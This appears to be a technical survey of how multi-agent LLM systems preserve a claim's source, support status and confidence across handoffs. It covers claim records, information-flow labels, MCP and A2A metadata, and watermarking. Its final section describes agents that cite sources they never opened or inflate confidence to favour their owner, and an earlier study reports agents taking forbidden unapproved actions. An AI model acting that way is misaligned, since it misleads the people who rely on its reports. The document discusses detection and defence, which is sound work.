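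The writer in the drug X example has only the summariser's sentence, and the small trial in paper Y may not be in its training data. It can omit or hedge the claim if it seems doubtful, but it can't check whether either change makes the answer more accurate.

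## Does a structured record attached to each claim prevent the loss?

The writer could judge a doubtful claim better if the evidence arrived with it. One way to send both is a claim record, a structured entry that holds a claim with its source, evidence, support status, confidence and history. The record helps only if agents fill it in correctly, copy it intact and consider it when they write. Most of the direct evidence concerns copying.

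### The fields of a claim record

The reader could send this record for drug X (the trial results are invented):

```
{
  "id": "c17",
  "claim": "A trial of 60 patients suggests that drug X may lower relapse",
  "source": "paper Y, table 2",
  "evidence": "relapsed within a year: 9 of 30 on drug X, 14 of 30 on placebo",
  "support_status": "supported",
  "confidence": 0.9,
  "confidence_about": "whether the reader copied table 2 correctly",
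  "history": ["reader wrote the claim", "checker compared it with table 2"]
}
```

The evidence field restores the size of the effect and the comparison group, which the reader's sentence left out. The writer can see from the field after the confidence estimate that 0.9 is not the chance that the drug works. Because the agent has to write something in an empty status field, the field may also work like the on-screen reminder that got people to mention reliability in their voice messages.

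Source, support status and confidence need separate fields because none can be inferred from the others. *Knowledization* (2026) tested this on 6,000 records and found 1,854 that had high confidence but insufficient support. An older proposal, *Micropublications* (2013), adds links between claims, so a reader can follow a chain of any length down to the experimental data. A nanopublication records where a single statement came from but doesn't build such chains.

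*The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (Ozturk and Aydiner, 2026) proposes a specification that requires an explicit "null" when an agent has no basis for filling in a field, with a reason that software can read, instead of a zero or a default score. The specification also separates the confidence a model declares from the confidence its evidence justifies, and records the gap between them. Ozturk and Aydiner work for the company that develops the system they evaluated, and they haven't yet tested the complete design.

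### Merging two records

A report sentence often rests on more than one record. Suppose a second reader finds paper W, a trial of 400 patients in which 52 of 200 relapsed on drug X and 54 of 200 on a placebo. Its record, c31, has a confidence of 0.8 because the scan was slightly blurred. The writer combines the two findings:

```
{
  "id": "c52",
  "claim": "Fewer patients relapsed on drug X in a trial of 60,
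            but a trial of 400 found almost no difference",
  "source": ["paper Y, table 2", "paper W, table 3"],
  "evidence": ["c17", "c31"],
  "conflict": "c17 and c31 point to different answers on drug X",
  "support_status": "not yet checked",
  "confidence": null,
  "confidence_about": "not recalculated since the merge",
  "history": ["writer merged c17 and c31"]
}
```

The writer has to keep both sources and the conflict between them. If it kept only paper Y, the record would look complete, and the doctor would not learn about the larger trial. The evidence field can point to the old records instead of repeating them, as long as the system still stores them.

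A writer who merges two claims has to determine the support status again, because the old labels applied to the original sentences. Otherwise, the writer could merge two claims marked "supported" into "Drug X lowers relapse" and keep the label, even though the two source tables together give little reason to believe the new claim.

The merged sentence also needs a newly calculated confidence, because it is right only if the readers copied both tables correctly. If their mistakes are independent, the chance of this is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If nobody knows how their mistakes are related, it could be anywhere from 0.7 to 0.8. The average of the two estimates, 0.85, is too high in every case. If both papers reported the same trial, an estimate of the drug's effect would also have to count that trial only once.

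Models can do some of this work, but not reliably. In *Evidence-Ledger Adjudication for Claim-Evidence Traceability*, Chen, Yu and Wang (2026) had an agent compare 2,335 claims from three fact-checking datasets with the evidence supplied for each. It chose the right relation for 67.6% of them, compared with 38.3% for the best simpler method. It also sent doubtful claims back to the author, including 1,270 of the 1,435 with contradictory, missing or mixed evidence, but also 295 of the 900 supported ones. Such an agent is useful for deciding what a person should check, but a new status label from it would be wrong about a third of the time. In their survey of agent provenance, Wang and colleagues say that future evaluations need to include claims derived from several passages.

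In *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, Li, Shung and Stadie (2026) trained models to adjust their confidence whenever the available evidence changed. On clinical diagnosis and questions that require several documents, this reduced the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, by up to 60%. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) splits a conclusion into smaller claims and marks each piece of evidence as supporting a claim, undermining it or leaving it unverified. A writer could use either approach to estimate confidence after merging records, though neither was designed for that.

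### Five agents pass on one sentence

Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested whether a record like c17 keeps a claim intact. They used FEVER claims labeled "not enough info", meaning the available evidence neither supports nor contradicts them. They don't state how many claims they used, but their percentages fit 500 claims with three runs each.

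Each claim passed through five agents in turn. Each agent was a separate call to a small open model, had no memory of earlier stages, and was told to write a concise verified summary for the next agent. In the text-only version, agents received and returned plain text. In the structured version, they received the claim with its support status, source, evidence and transmission history, and returned all of these in JSON. No agent received new evidence.

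Cao and Dou ran both versions with the same model at all five stages, once for each of five models, and averaged the results. They also ran a mixed chain in a fixed order: Qwen3 8B, Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Granite 3.3 8B.

The study measured changes in meaning by using an NLI model to test whether the original claim followed from the agent's output, and whether the output followed from the original. If each follows from the other, the output counts as *equivalent*. If only the original follows from the output, the agent has added something, and the output counts as *expanded*. For example, "Drug X lowers relapse and has few side effects" is an expanded version of "Drug X lowers relapse". If only the output follows from the original, it counts as *contracted*. If neither follows from the other, the output counts as *lost*. An output that conflicts with the original counts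 as *contradicted*, regardless of the other results.

A second measure, unsupported detail accretion, splits the output into small factual units and gives the share that neither the original claim nor the available evidence supports. In the example about side effects, one of the two units is unsupported, so the score is 0.5. A third, semantic drift, measures the overall distance in meaning from the original, starting at 0. The last measure is the share of outputs that preserve the whole record, which means valid JSON, the same status, source and evidence that the agent received, and a correct history.

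These are the results after the fifth agent:

| Measure | One model, text only | One model, with record | Five models, text only | Five models, with record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | 62.7% | 97.0% | 31.3% | 95.7% |
| Expanded | 14.7% | 0.5% | 28.9% | 0.7% |
| Contracted | 3.9% | 0.04% | 6.7% | 0.1% |
| Contradicted | 11.4% | 1.6% | 20.7% | 2.1% |
| Lost | 7.4% | 1.0% | 12.3% | 1.4% |
| Unsupported detail | 0.311 | 0.021 | 0.590 | 0.029 |
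| Semantic drift | 0.104 | 0.006 | 0.194 | 0.007 |
| Whole record preserved | – | 91.5% | – | 99.9% |

The differences are far too large to be due to chance. The 99.9% in the last row is misleading because it describes only the last agent. One stage earlier, Mistral preserved the whole record in only 64.6% of its outputs. Cao and Dou don't report which checks Mistral failed, so it may have lost the source or merely miscounted the handoffs. Mistral was also the weakest agent in the text-only chain, where the share of equivalent claims fell from 79.3% to 41.6% at its stage.

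Granite could score 99.9% straight after Mistral because the check compares each output with the record that the agent received, so an agent that faithfully copies a damaged record passes. The stage results still limit how often the record can have survived the whole chain. That share is at most the pass rate of the weakest stage, and at least 100% minus the sum of the failure rates at all five stages. For the mixed chain, this puts it between 64.2% and 64.6%. For the single-model chains, where 84.3% to 93.6% of outputs passed at each stage, it is between 52% and 84%.

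### How much of the gain is copying?

The record gives each agent a field containing one finished sentence, and the easiest way to fill the same field in the output is to copy that sentence. The first three agents in the mixed chain apparently did so, since all their outputs were equivalent to the original and semantic drift was 0.000. Much of the record's advantage appeared after just one agent. With a single model throughout, 98.1% of claims with a record were equivalent at that point, compared with 74.7% without one. This gap of 23 percentage points is about two thirds of the final gap of 34.

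Copying a claim is often the right thing to do at a handoff, so this is a real benefit. But a summariser with forty findings and one page can't copy them all, and a writer who merges two records has to write a new sentence. Cao and Dou tested neither case. FEVER's claims are also mostly unhedged statements, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a record preserves hedges such as "may".

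The experiment also doesn't show which part of the record helped. A control could send the same JSON with only the claim filled in. If 97% of claims still came through intact, the format would explain the result without the source or support status. Cao and Dou leave the contribution of individual parts to future work. They also don't explain what the source and evidence fields contained for claims designed to lack sufficient evidence.

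The word "verified" in the instructions may have widened the gap. An agent asked to write a verified summary from a bare sentence might correct it from memory or add details that make it sound checked, while a record that marks the evidence as insufficient gives an agent a reason not to. The scoring may have widened the gap further. If a text-only agent added "this could not be confirmed", that would probably count as unsupported detail, whereas an agent with a record could put the same caution in the status field without penalty.

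### Format and contents tested separately

Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Without Rules*, compared several handoff formats on the same material. They wrote 36 short workplace conversations containing facts and phrases that govern how to use them. Some of these phrases were hedges ("not confirmed") and some were attributions ("Alex told me this privately"), while others restricted who could be told. A judge model scored how well the phrases survived the handoff, from 0 if all were lost to 1 if all were preserved:

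| Handoff format | GPT-5 mini | DeepSeek-R1 32B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Free text, with an instruction to keep such phrases | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Template with fixed sections | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Structured record with typed fields | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

The structured record did worse than free text for two of the three models and worse than the fixed template for all three, partly because models paraphrased more when they filled in fields, which lowers the score even if the meaning survives. The record did prevent some complete losses for DeepSeek, which dropped 4% of the phrases with the record and 11% in free text. Still, these results cast doubt on whether structure by itself produced the gain in Cao and Dou's experiment, where agents received a finished record and only had to return it. Here, the model had to build the record from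 a conversation, as the reader has to do with paper Y.

A length limit caused much more loss than the choice of format. When a handoff could contain only 25 words, facts such as times and names still scored at least 0.97 with all three models. Hedges scored 0.48 for GPT-5 mini and 0.38 for DeepSeek, and attributions scored lowest, at 0.29 and 0.08.

Wang, Goyal and colleagues also tested what happens when a field is wrong. They gave agents a record of who was allowed to learn each fact, based on their own correct annotations. GPT-5 mini revealed none of the protected facts in 48 trials. When the researchers reversed the meaning of the field, it revealed them in 44, the same number as when no restriction was stated. A record that wrongly marks "Drug X lowers relapse" as supported could mislead the writer in the same way.

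Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, tested which fields matter. In their tasks, an agent had to notice that an action, such as sending a document outside the company, still lacked approval. They took 64 handoffs, most of which had weakened this requirement, and added up to four pieces of information: a label that the action must stop, the missing condition, the person who could resolve it and a safe alternative. They then gave each version to two agents:

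| Information added to the handoff | Agent recognised the requirement | Agent took the forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.2% | 85.2% |
| All four | 99.2% | 0% |
| All except the stop label | 40.6% | 7.0% |
| All except one of the others | 90.6–92.2% | 0% |

In a related test with newly written handoffs, the stop label alone reduced forbidden actions from 81.2% to 0%, while the missing condition alone left them at 73.4%. The closest counterpart in a claim record is the support status. Its effect is probably weaker, because a stop label is a direct instruction, while a writer who sees "not supported" must still decide how to phrase the claim. But the result suggests that a developer with room for only a few fields should keep the status.

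### Receivers that ignore the record

Unlike Cao and Dou, Sun and colleagues measured what the next agent did. Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026) did too, in *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, by having models take over another agent's unfinished tasks. GPT-5.4 met every requirement in 52.1% of 739 tasks when it received a structured list of facts, decisions, completed actions and remaining work, compared with 42.8% when it received a prose summary of the same length and 57.9% when it received the full history. Part of the structured list's advantage over prose arose because some summaries were cut off to match the length. On 429 tasks without this problem, its lead in average score was 3.0 points out of 100, down from 5.4.

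Some models also ignored information in the record. In one task, the record showed that an earlier agent had already updated an order's address, but two of the six models updated it again. This happened in only 2 of the 114 cases in which the record clearly marked the update as complete.

Models seem to have more trouble with numbers that describe reliability. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, gave two small models multiple-choice questions with a hint from a source of stated accuracy. With four options, a source that is right with probability r should multiply the odds of the answer it suggests by:

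```
3r / (1 − r)
```

A hint from a source that is right 25% of the time is no better than guessing, so it should not change the odds of the suggested answer. Raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should make those odds about 360 times as high. In the experiment, they became about 4.3 times as high for Qwen 3.5 2B and 1.5 times as high for Gemma 4 E2B. Both models moved towards the suggested answer even when the prompt stated that the source was never right, but they moved away from X when the hint was "the answer is not (X)". A writer built on such a model might therefore respond to the word "contradicted" but barely to a confidence of 0.05.

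These models have only about 2 billion parameters, and the largest models might do better, as they did when weighing reports that shared a source. But earlier research found the same weakness in other models. *Not All Contexts Are Equal* (2024) reported that ChatGPT was not very sensitive to credibility labels on documents. In *From Evidence to Belief* (2025), models' stated confidence did not differ significantly between reliable and unreliable evidence. In *ConflictScore* (2026), a model assessed how trustworthy its documents were before revising its answers, and the score rose only from 85.03 to 85.19.

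An agent's ability to check a claim may matter more than the claim's label. In *The Civilization Framework*, Liu (2026) gave a frontier model false claims from another agent in an experiment with 1,908 trials. When the claim came first and the model had limited means of checking it, the model adopted the claim in 54.2% of its answers, compared with 4.2% when it could check fully. Labeling the claim's source helped in only one of the two planned analyses. Liu treats all these results as exploratory because a check on how the model used its tools failed. They are consistent with the case for the source field, which is most useful if the writer can open paper Y.

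People can ignore records too. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) showed 26 researchers which claims in a model's answer had support in the source papers and which did not. The researchers trusted the model less than with ordinary citations, but relied on its text just as much when editing it. They were working under time pressure, as the doctor probably is, and many found that the extra information cluttered the screen.

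### Length and false precision

The record for drug X is six or seven times as long as the claim inside it. Forty such records would take roughly 5,000 tokens, more than twice the 1,000 to 2,000 that Anthropic describes for a subagent's summary. When Wang, Goyal and colleagues compared handoff formats, structured records were the longest, at 4 to 8.5 times the length of the original conversation. The conversations averaged only 29 words, so field names alone made up much of the records' length, and the ratio would be lower for a long paper.

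*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) describes the trade-off in a theoretical model. A longer input makes each of the agent's steps more likely to fail, which is the attention tax. The handoff tax is the additional failure caused by what a summary leaves out. In these terms, a record is worth sending if its fields prevent more errors than its length causes.

*Handoff Debt* (2026) found that coding agents given their predecessor's complete log started with a large prompt but often used fewer tokens in total, because they had less to rediscover. Structured notes, with fields for the evidence seen and what remained uncertain, were most useful once the predecessor had run tests, since the code doesn't show which tests failed. In several other conditions, free-form summaries did about as well. Agents could also trust the predecessor's interpretation too much, and one model solved a slightly smaller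 share of the unfinished tasks when given notes.

A confidence field can also make a guess look like a measurement. The reader may write 0.9 because the format requires a number, and the writer can't distinguish that number from a 0.9 based on past accuracy. Even a well-measured score doesn't show the cause of the doubt, and *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* adds that different causes call for different responses. Entering "null" at least avoids false precision, and the evidence and conflict fields can explain the doubt in words.

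Training may make a confidence estimate more useful. In *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) first trained one agent to estimate how likely its answers were to be correct, then trained a second agent on the first agent's reports. During the second stage, they hid the confidence estimate to find which words in the second agent's output depended on it, and gave those words more weight in training. The pair answered more questions correctly than similar systems without a confidence field, and the estimate measurably affected the second agent's decisions. The method requires access to the models' weights, so developers who only send text to a commercial model can't use it.

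## Should the model or the surrounding software carry the record?

In Cao and Dou's experiment, the models had to copy each claim record into their own output and sometimes damaged it. Ordinary software would have copied every record exactly. It could also keep the records in a database where no model can change them.

But software can't determine which of the summariser's forty notes belongs to the sentence about drug X. A model can read the sentence and pick a note, though it may pick the wrong one. Developers have tried several ways to divide this work between models and software.

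### References to stored originals

In one design, the reader saves its note in a file, and its message includes only a short reference, such as a file name, which any later agent can use to open the note.

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, published in June 2025, describes a system in which a lead agent plans the research and starts subagents that search in parallel. The lead agent reads their findings and decides whether to search further. A separate citation agent then goes through the documents and the finished report to find where citations belong. The article also recommends letting subagents save some kinds of results outside the conversation and return only references, which prevents information loss and saves the tokens needed to copy long results.

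In its published prompt, Anthropic tells the citation agent to add citations without changing the text. Software can enforce this by removing the citations and comparing the remaining text with the original report. This protects the report from another rewrite, but it also stops the citation agent from restoring a hedge. If the report contains "Drug X lowers relapse", the agent can cite paper Y or leave the sentence uncited, but it can't add "may".

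As in any second pass, the citation agent may find a different source from the one the lead agent used. But it can at least search the documents, not just the subagents' summaries.

Anthropic hasn't published a measurement of how well the citation agent works. Its system, with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents, did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone on an internal test of research tasks, but that figure covers the whole system and models now several generations old. A judge model scored whether cited sources matched the claims, but Anthropic's article doesn't give those scores. The closest evidence comes from AI-Q, where citation precision rose when the orchestrator received raw snippets instead of notes.

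A reference is also a piece of text that a model has to copy. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), the standard for connecting models to tools and data, now relies on such copying. Its July 2026 version dropped the sessions in which a server could remember earlier calls, as the announcement explains (Model Context Protocol, 2026). To keep something between calls, a server can return a handle, such as "bsk_a1b2c3", which the model copies into the next call. MCP's *Tools* (2026) advises servers to return a clear error for an unknown or expired handle, so that the model can recover.

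An error message helps only if the miscopied reference doesn't match another note. If the forty notes are numbered 1 to 40, a model that writes 17 instead of 27 gets a real note about something else. With long random codes, a slip almost always produces a code that doesn't exist, which the software can report. Neither scheme helps if the model picks the wrong note and copies its reference correctly.

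References also stop working when someone deletes the files. The shopping basket in MCP's example expires after 24 hours, but a doctor may want to check an answer six months later.

Opening the originals uses up the space that the summary saved. If each of the forty originals is 2,000 tokens long, opening them all takes 80,000 tokens, while opening three takes 6,000. A model therefore has to choose which to open, and it may skip the one behind a sentence that sounds certain. More precise references reduce the amount it has to read. In a sample instruction on lecture slides from UT Austin, the orchestrator asks a subagent for the cause of a fault and the file and line that show it. The orchestrator can then check one line instead of a whole file.

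### Labels that software carries through every step

A stored original keeps the record of its source, but a new sentence based on it doesn't automatically get one. Information-flow control, an older technique from computer security, addresses this by attaching a label to each piece of data and calculating each result's label from the labels of its inputs. CaMeL, from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, and FIDES, from Microsoft, applied the technique to language-model agents in 2025.

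Both systems restrict what an agent may do with data from untrusted sources. Their labels could also help trace claims. Wang and colleagues observe that the same retrieved passage is "evidence" in research on citations and a "taint source" in research on security.

In CaMeL, one model reads the user's request and writes a short program. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and keeps the labels. A second model extracts information from documents but can't use tools. For drug X, the program and its labels might look like this:

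```
note_y = read(paper_Y)             label: {paper Y}
note_w = read(paper_W)             label: {paper W}
page   = summarise(note_y, note_w) label: {paper Y, paper W}
answer = write(page)               label: {paper Y, paper W}
```

The software combines the sources by taking their union:

```
sources(result) = sources(input 1) ∪ sources(input 2) ∪ …
```

Other parts of a label follow different rules. Suppose the summariser combines paper Y with a hospital's confidential audit:

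| Part of the label | Paper Y | Hospital audit | Summary of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | Paper Y | Audit | Paper Y and audit |
| Who may read it | Anyone | Hospital staff | Hospital staff |
| Trust | Outside source | Hospital's own data | Outside source |

The summary's label takes the stricter limit on readers and the lower level of trust from its two sources. Before an action such as sending an email, the software compares the label with a policy and blocks the action if they conflict. The models can't override this check, because the software doesn't get the label from them.

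The drawback is that labels spread, which security researchers call label creep. The software can't see which inputs affected which words, so to be safe it has to assume that every input affected every word. If the writer reads ten summary pages, each based on forty notes, every sentence of its answer carries a label listing 400 notes. The note behind the sentence about drug X is somewhere in that list, but the doctor would have to find it.

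Once a model has read an untrusted document, everything it writes afterwards has to carry the lower trust level. FIDES slows this spread by storing some documents in variables outside the model's context window. The model can pass a variable to a tool without reading the document in it. A summariser can't use this method for the notes it summarises, since it has to read them.

A developer can also make the labels more precise by giving the summariser fewer notes per call. With one note per call, each sentence has only one possible source, but the system needs forty calls and the summariser can never compare two findings. Four notes per call would take ten calls and leave four possible sources for each sentence. A checker could then remove the sources that don't support the sentence, although that again depends on a model's or a person's judgement.

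These restrictions can prevent an agent from finishing its task. On AgentDojo, a benchmark with tasks such as managing email and bank accounts, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without it. Some of this gap has a cause other than the labels. CaMeL's first model has to write its program without seeing the documents, but some tasks require an agent to read something before deciding what to do next.

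The AgentDojo result measures finished tasks, not whether a label leads a reader to the right source. Wang and colleagues also advise more caution about research on information flow in agents than about citation research, because less of it has been peer reviewed. They say CaMeL has passed peer review but FIDES hasn't.

As a record of claims, labels also cover only the documents the system supplied, so they leave out anything the model drew from its training data. They can't replace a confidence estimate either. The software combines two trust levels by keeping the lower one, but doing the same with confidences usually overstates the chance that both findings are right. If the findings are independent evidence for the same claim, it understates the chance that the claim is right.

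### Metadata fields in agent protocols

Software from different developers can carry a record only if the developers agree where to put it. MCP covers the connection between a model and its tools, while the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) covers messages between agents. Google published A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation two months later. More than 150 organisations support it, according to the Agentic AI Foundation.

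Neither protocol requires a source or a confidence estimate:

| | MCP, July 2026 version | A2A, version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Where a source can go | A link, structured output or free metadata | A link, structured data or free metadata |
| Where confidence can go | Structured output or free metadata | Structured data or free metadata |
| Does the protocol require either? | No | No |
| How developers can require them | An output schema | An extension |

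In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), each item in a tool's result can have three optional annotations: its intended audience, its priority and the time of its last change. The protocol defines priority as importance, on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the item is effectively required. A developer could easily mistake this number for confidence, but a warning that table 2 is hard to read could have a priority of 1 and be very uncertain.

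MCP messages also have a "_meta" field for additional information. The Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) reserves some entries in this field, such as the protocol version, the names of the programs at both ends and identifiers for an OpenTelemetry trace. None of these is for a claim's source or the confidence in it, though official extensions can add more reserved entries.

A developer who wants to require a source can do so with an output schema, a description of the fields that a tool's result must contain. For a tool that reads papers, it could be:

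```
"outputSchema": {
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "claim":            {"type": "string"},
    "source":           {"type": "string"},
    "confidence":       {"type": ["number", "null"],
                         "minimum": 0, "maximum": 1},
    "confidence_about": {"type": "string"}
  },
  "required": ["claim", "source", "confidence", "confidence_about"]
}
```

If a tool has an output schema, MCP requires the server's results to follow it and recommends that the receiving program check them. If the schema requires a source, this check would reject a result without one but accept "paper Q" even if no such paper existed. It would also accept an empty string unless the developer set a minimum length.

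The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* leaves more to the agents, which can work together without sharing their internal thoughts, plans or tools. This lets two companies connect their agents without revealing how those agents work, but the receiving agent may get no information about how the other one reached its answer.

An A2A message consists of parts. According to Instaclustr, each part holds text, raw data, a link or structured data, and can have arbitrary metadata. A claim record would fit in either the structured data or the metadata. But if one hospital's agent names a field "confidence" and another's looks for "certainty", the second agent will miss the value. Extensions can solve this. An agent lists the extensions it supports in its Agent Card, a published description of itself, and version 1.0 lets developers declare requirements for them, according to *What's New in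 A2A Protocol v1.0*. An extension for claim records could define what each field means and prevent object drift between agents that use it.

Even then, a field reaches the next model only if the receiving software includes it in the prompt. If the software forwards only the text, the writer receives the same bare sentence as before. If the software includes the metadata as text, the writer can still drop or change it when writing its own message. To prevent that, the software would have to keep its own copy and attach it again after each step, which brings back the problem of matching records to new sentences.

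### A hidden signal in the text

Metadata gets lost when someone copies an answer into an email. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to make a text's authors identifiable from the text itself. The method, Implicit Execution Tracing (IET), is a form of watermarking, which hides a statistical signal in a model's choice of words.

Each agent has a secret key. Before the model chooses a token, the software slightly raises the probability of some tokens and lowers that of others. The key and the preceding token determine which ones. A reader won't notice, but an auditor who has all the keys can calculate how well each token fits each agent's preferences. Individual tokens reveal little, so the auditor averages over a window of 64:

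```
score of agent a at position t = (x₁(a) + x₂(a) + … + x₆₄(a)) / 64
```

Here x₁(a) to x₆₄(a) are the scores of the 64 tokens in the window that starts at t. Their average should be clearly positive for the agent that wrote the tokens and close to zero for the others. The auditor uses changes in these averages to divide the text into segments and assigns each segment to one agent.

In the main test, teams of four to six agents, all using Llama 3.1 8B, worked on tasks together, and the auditor received their combined text without any names. The table shows the share of tokens assigned to the right agent when the team worked as a chain:

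| Agents in the chain | GPT-5 mini, from the text alone | Best earlier watermark | IET |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32.1% | 83.4% | 86.3% |
| 5 | 25.7% | 78.6% | 85.1% |
| 6 | 19.8% | 79.1% | 82.9% |

GPT-5 mini did little better than guessing, so the style and content of the text gave it few clues. The best earlier watermarks came within 3 to 7 points of IET in these chains, so most of IET's advantage comes from having a watermark at all. The signal made no significant difference to accuracy on arithmetic and school mathematics, but each test had only 100 problems, so a small loss could have gone unnoticed.

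Nian and colleagues also tested whether the recovered names help to find the cause of a failure. A model that read the whole transcript identified the responsible agent in 54% of cases with the original names, 4% with the names removed, and 24% with the names that IET recovered. The 4% isn't very informative, because a model can hardly name an agent whose name is missing, so the gap between 24% and 54% is a clearer measure of how much was still lost.

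Rewriting the text weakens the signal. Translating it into French and back lowered accuracy by at most 2.4 percentage points, but translating it into Chinese and back lowered accuracy by more than 5 points. Replacing a tenth of the segments with unmarked text lowered it by 5.6 points. In these tests, the auditor already knew where each segment began and ended, so the losses could be larger in practice.

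The main problem for the drug X pipeline is that the test text contained every agent's own words, whereas the doctor sees only the writer's. Because the writer generates its answer from scratch, IET would assign "Drug X lowers relapse" to the writer, even if the reader had misread the table. Sentences that the writer copied word for word should keep some of the earlier agent's signal, but one short sentence contains far fewer than 64 tokens.

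IET identifies which agent wrote a passage, but not the evidence behind it. Even a perfect result would give the doctor no information about paper Y. IET is most useful when several agents each contribute long passages to a report and the logs are missing. It requires control over how the model chooses its tokens, so developers can't add it to a commercial model that returns only finished text.

### False sources and inflated scores

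IET assumes that agents use their keys honestly, and the other designs also depend on truthful entries in the record. But an agent can name a source it never opened or assign 0.95 confidence to a guess. It may be mistaken, or it may belong to a company that benefits from the claim, such as the manufacturer of drug X. Software that copies the record exactly will also copy the false entry.

The protocols offer limited help. In MCP, a server reports its own name and version, and nothing verifies them, so MCP advises against using them for security decisions. In A2A, publishers can sign their Agent Cards. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* points out that the recipient needs a policy on which signers to accept, as well as a valid signature. The signature covers the agent's description of itself but not the claims it later sends.

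Signing the claim records would go further, but as with C2PA, a signature shows only who signed something and that nobody has changed it since. A signature is more useful when the signer isn't the agent making the claim. If the search tool signs the text of paper Y before returning it, anyone with the signed copy can detect a table that the reader invented and attributed to the paper.

Which check works depends on what is false:

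| False entry in the record | What can reveal it |
|---|---|
| Someone changed the record after the agent sent it | A signature |
| The source doesn't exist | A lookup, or a log of the pages the search tool returned |
| The quoted passage isn't in the source | An exact comparison of the text |
| The passage is real but doesn't support the claim | A person or model that reads both |
| The record leaves out a larger trial with a different result | A new search |
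| The confidence is too high | The agent's results on many earlier claims |

Software can do the first three checks without understanding the claim, provided it can access the source. The fourth check, which "Drug X lowers relapse" fails, needs a reader's judgement. The model that does this check can also make mistakes, especially if it is the same model that wrote the claim.

Checking every source can be impractical, but checking a random sample still discourages false ones. Suppose an agent sends 200 claims, ten of them with a false source, and every check is accurate. Checking 20 claims at random has a 66% chance of finding at least one of the ten, and checking 60 has a 97% chance. The agent must not know in advance which claims the orchestrator will check.

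An inflated score is harder to detect, because the orchestrator has to compare many of the agent's past scores with its results. If it has checked 200 of the agent's claims marked 0.9 and only 140 were right, it can treat the next 0.9 as roughly 0.7. This works only while the agent behaves as it did before. An agent that is accurate about most drugs but exaggerates the benefits of drug X could still have a good average, so the orchestrator would have to check claims that favor the agent's owner separately.

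The orchestrator also has to know that the claims come from the same agent. If agents can choose their own names, an agent with a bad record can return under a new name. Verifying signatures prevents an agent from claiming another's good record, and giving unknown signers no credit removes most of the benefit of taking a new name.
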